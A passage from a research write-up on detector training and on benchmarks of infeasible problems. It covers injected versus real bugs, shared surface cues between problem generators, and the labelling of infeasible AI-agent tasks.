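Recall could have dropped because the detector had learned the marks left by injection, or because real bugs are harder to find. A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. He et al. trained detectors in two phases, first on the balanced injected data and then on a set where bugs were rare. The bugs in the second phase were injected in one version and real in the other. The table shows the results on real bugs, in percent, for variable misuse and for wrong operators, such as "<" in place of "<=".

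| Bugs in the second phase | Misuse: precision | Misuse: recall | Operators: precision | Operators: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Real | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

The second version serves as the reference model. For wrong operators, it found more than seven times as many real bugs as the first detector, so the first missed most of them because of its training data, not because they were too hard. For variable misuse, even the detector trained on real bugs found only about one in seven, so difficulty probably explains more of the performance loss there.

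The injected bugs were still useful, since a detector trained only on the real data labelled every function in the misuse test as correct and had a recall of 25.9% on operator bugs. The real data contained only 626 misuse bugs and 872 operator bugs, too few to learn from alone but enough to correct a detector already trained on about 150,000 injected ones. Training on both sources in a single phase worked much less well, because the injected bugs far outnumbered the real ones. A developer of infeasible problems could try the same order, training first on easily constructed instances and then on a smaller set of solver-labelled or naturally infeasible ones.

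Natural data can also contain misleading regularities. He and colleagues ran their operator detector on 1,118 other code repositories and inspected 100 of its warnings by hand. Only six were bugs, while 80 concerned coding style, mostly the use of one comparison operator where Python's conventions prefer another. The real training data had labeled such cases as bugs, so the detector learned to report them.

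### When two generators share a cue

A model can also pass a transfer test because the new generator produces the same surface cue as the old one. The eight-clause core of Gal and colleagues and the pigeonhole cores of Selsam and colleagues come from different programs, but both concentrate the contradiction in a few clauses on a few variables. A model that has learned to detect such clusters might do well on both, but it would find none in a Tseitin formula on an expander graph, whose contradiction involves the whole graph.

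As described earlier, different language models also seem to share some writing patterns, so having another model write the contradictions in mathematics problems is hardly a different way of constructing the problems.

A developer can look for shared cues with little compute by training the audit's simple classifiers on the training families and testing them on the omitted one. If the classifiers beat chance there, the families share a cue, and the language model's score on the omitted family is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that the cue can't explain it. If they do no better than chance, the families may still share a cue the classifiers can't detect.

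The omitted families should therefore differ in how the contradiction arises, not just in which program wrote them. For logical formulas, a varied set could include:

- contradictions confined to a few clauses
- parity contradictions that involve the whole formula
- random formulas near the threshold, labelled by a solver
- infeasible formulas from real applications, such as checking hardware designs

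Suitable formulas of the last kind are hard to find. According to Li and colleagues, established collections often have fewer than 100 instances from one domain, or formulas with more than ten million variables and clauses. With 50 feasible and 50 infeasible instances, the standard error of the balanced accuracy can reach five points, so a test of that size would detect only large failures.

Tasks for AI agents need the same variety. Cheng and colleagues used only tasks with a fixed list of tools, and made them infeasible by removing the tools that all successful runs had in common. A model trained on such tasks could learn to stop whenever the list is shorter than usual or a familiar tool is missing, without checking whether the remaining tools are enough. A test for this would include feasible tasks with unneeded tools removed, and tasks that keep all their tools but contain an impossible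 request, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket.

The labels need checking as well. A tool that every successful run used may still be unnecessary, because the task may have another solution that none of those runs used. If a model finds that solution, the grader would count a correct answer as a failure to recognise an infeasible task.
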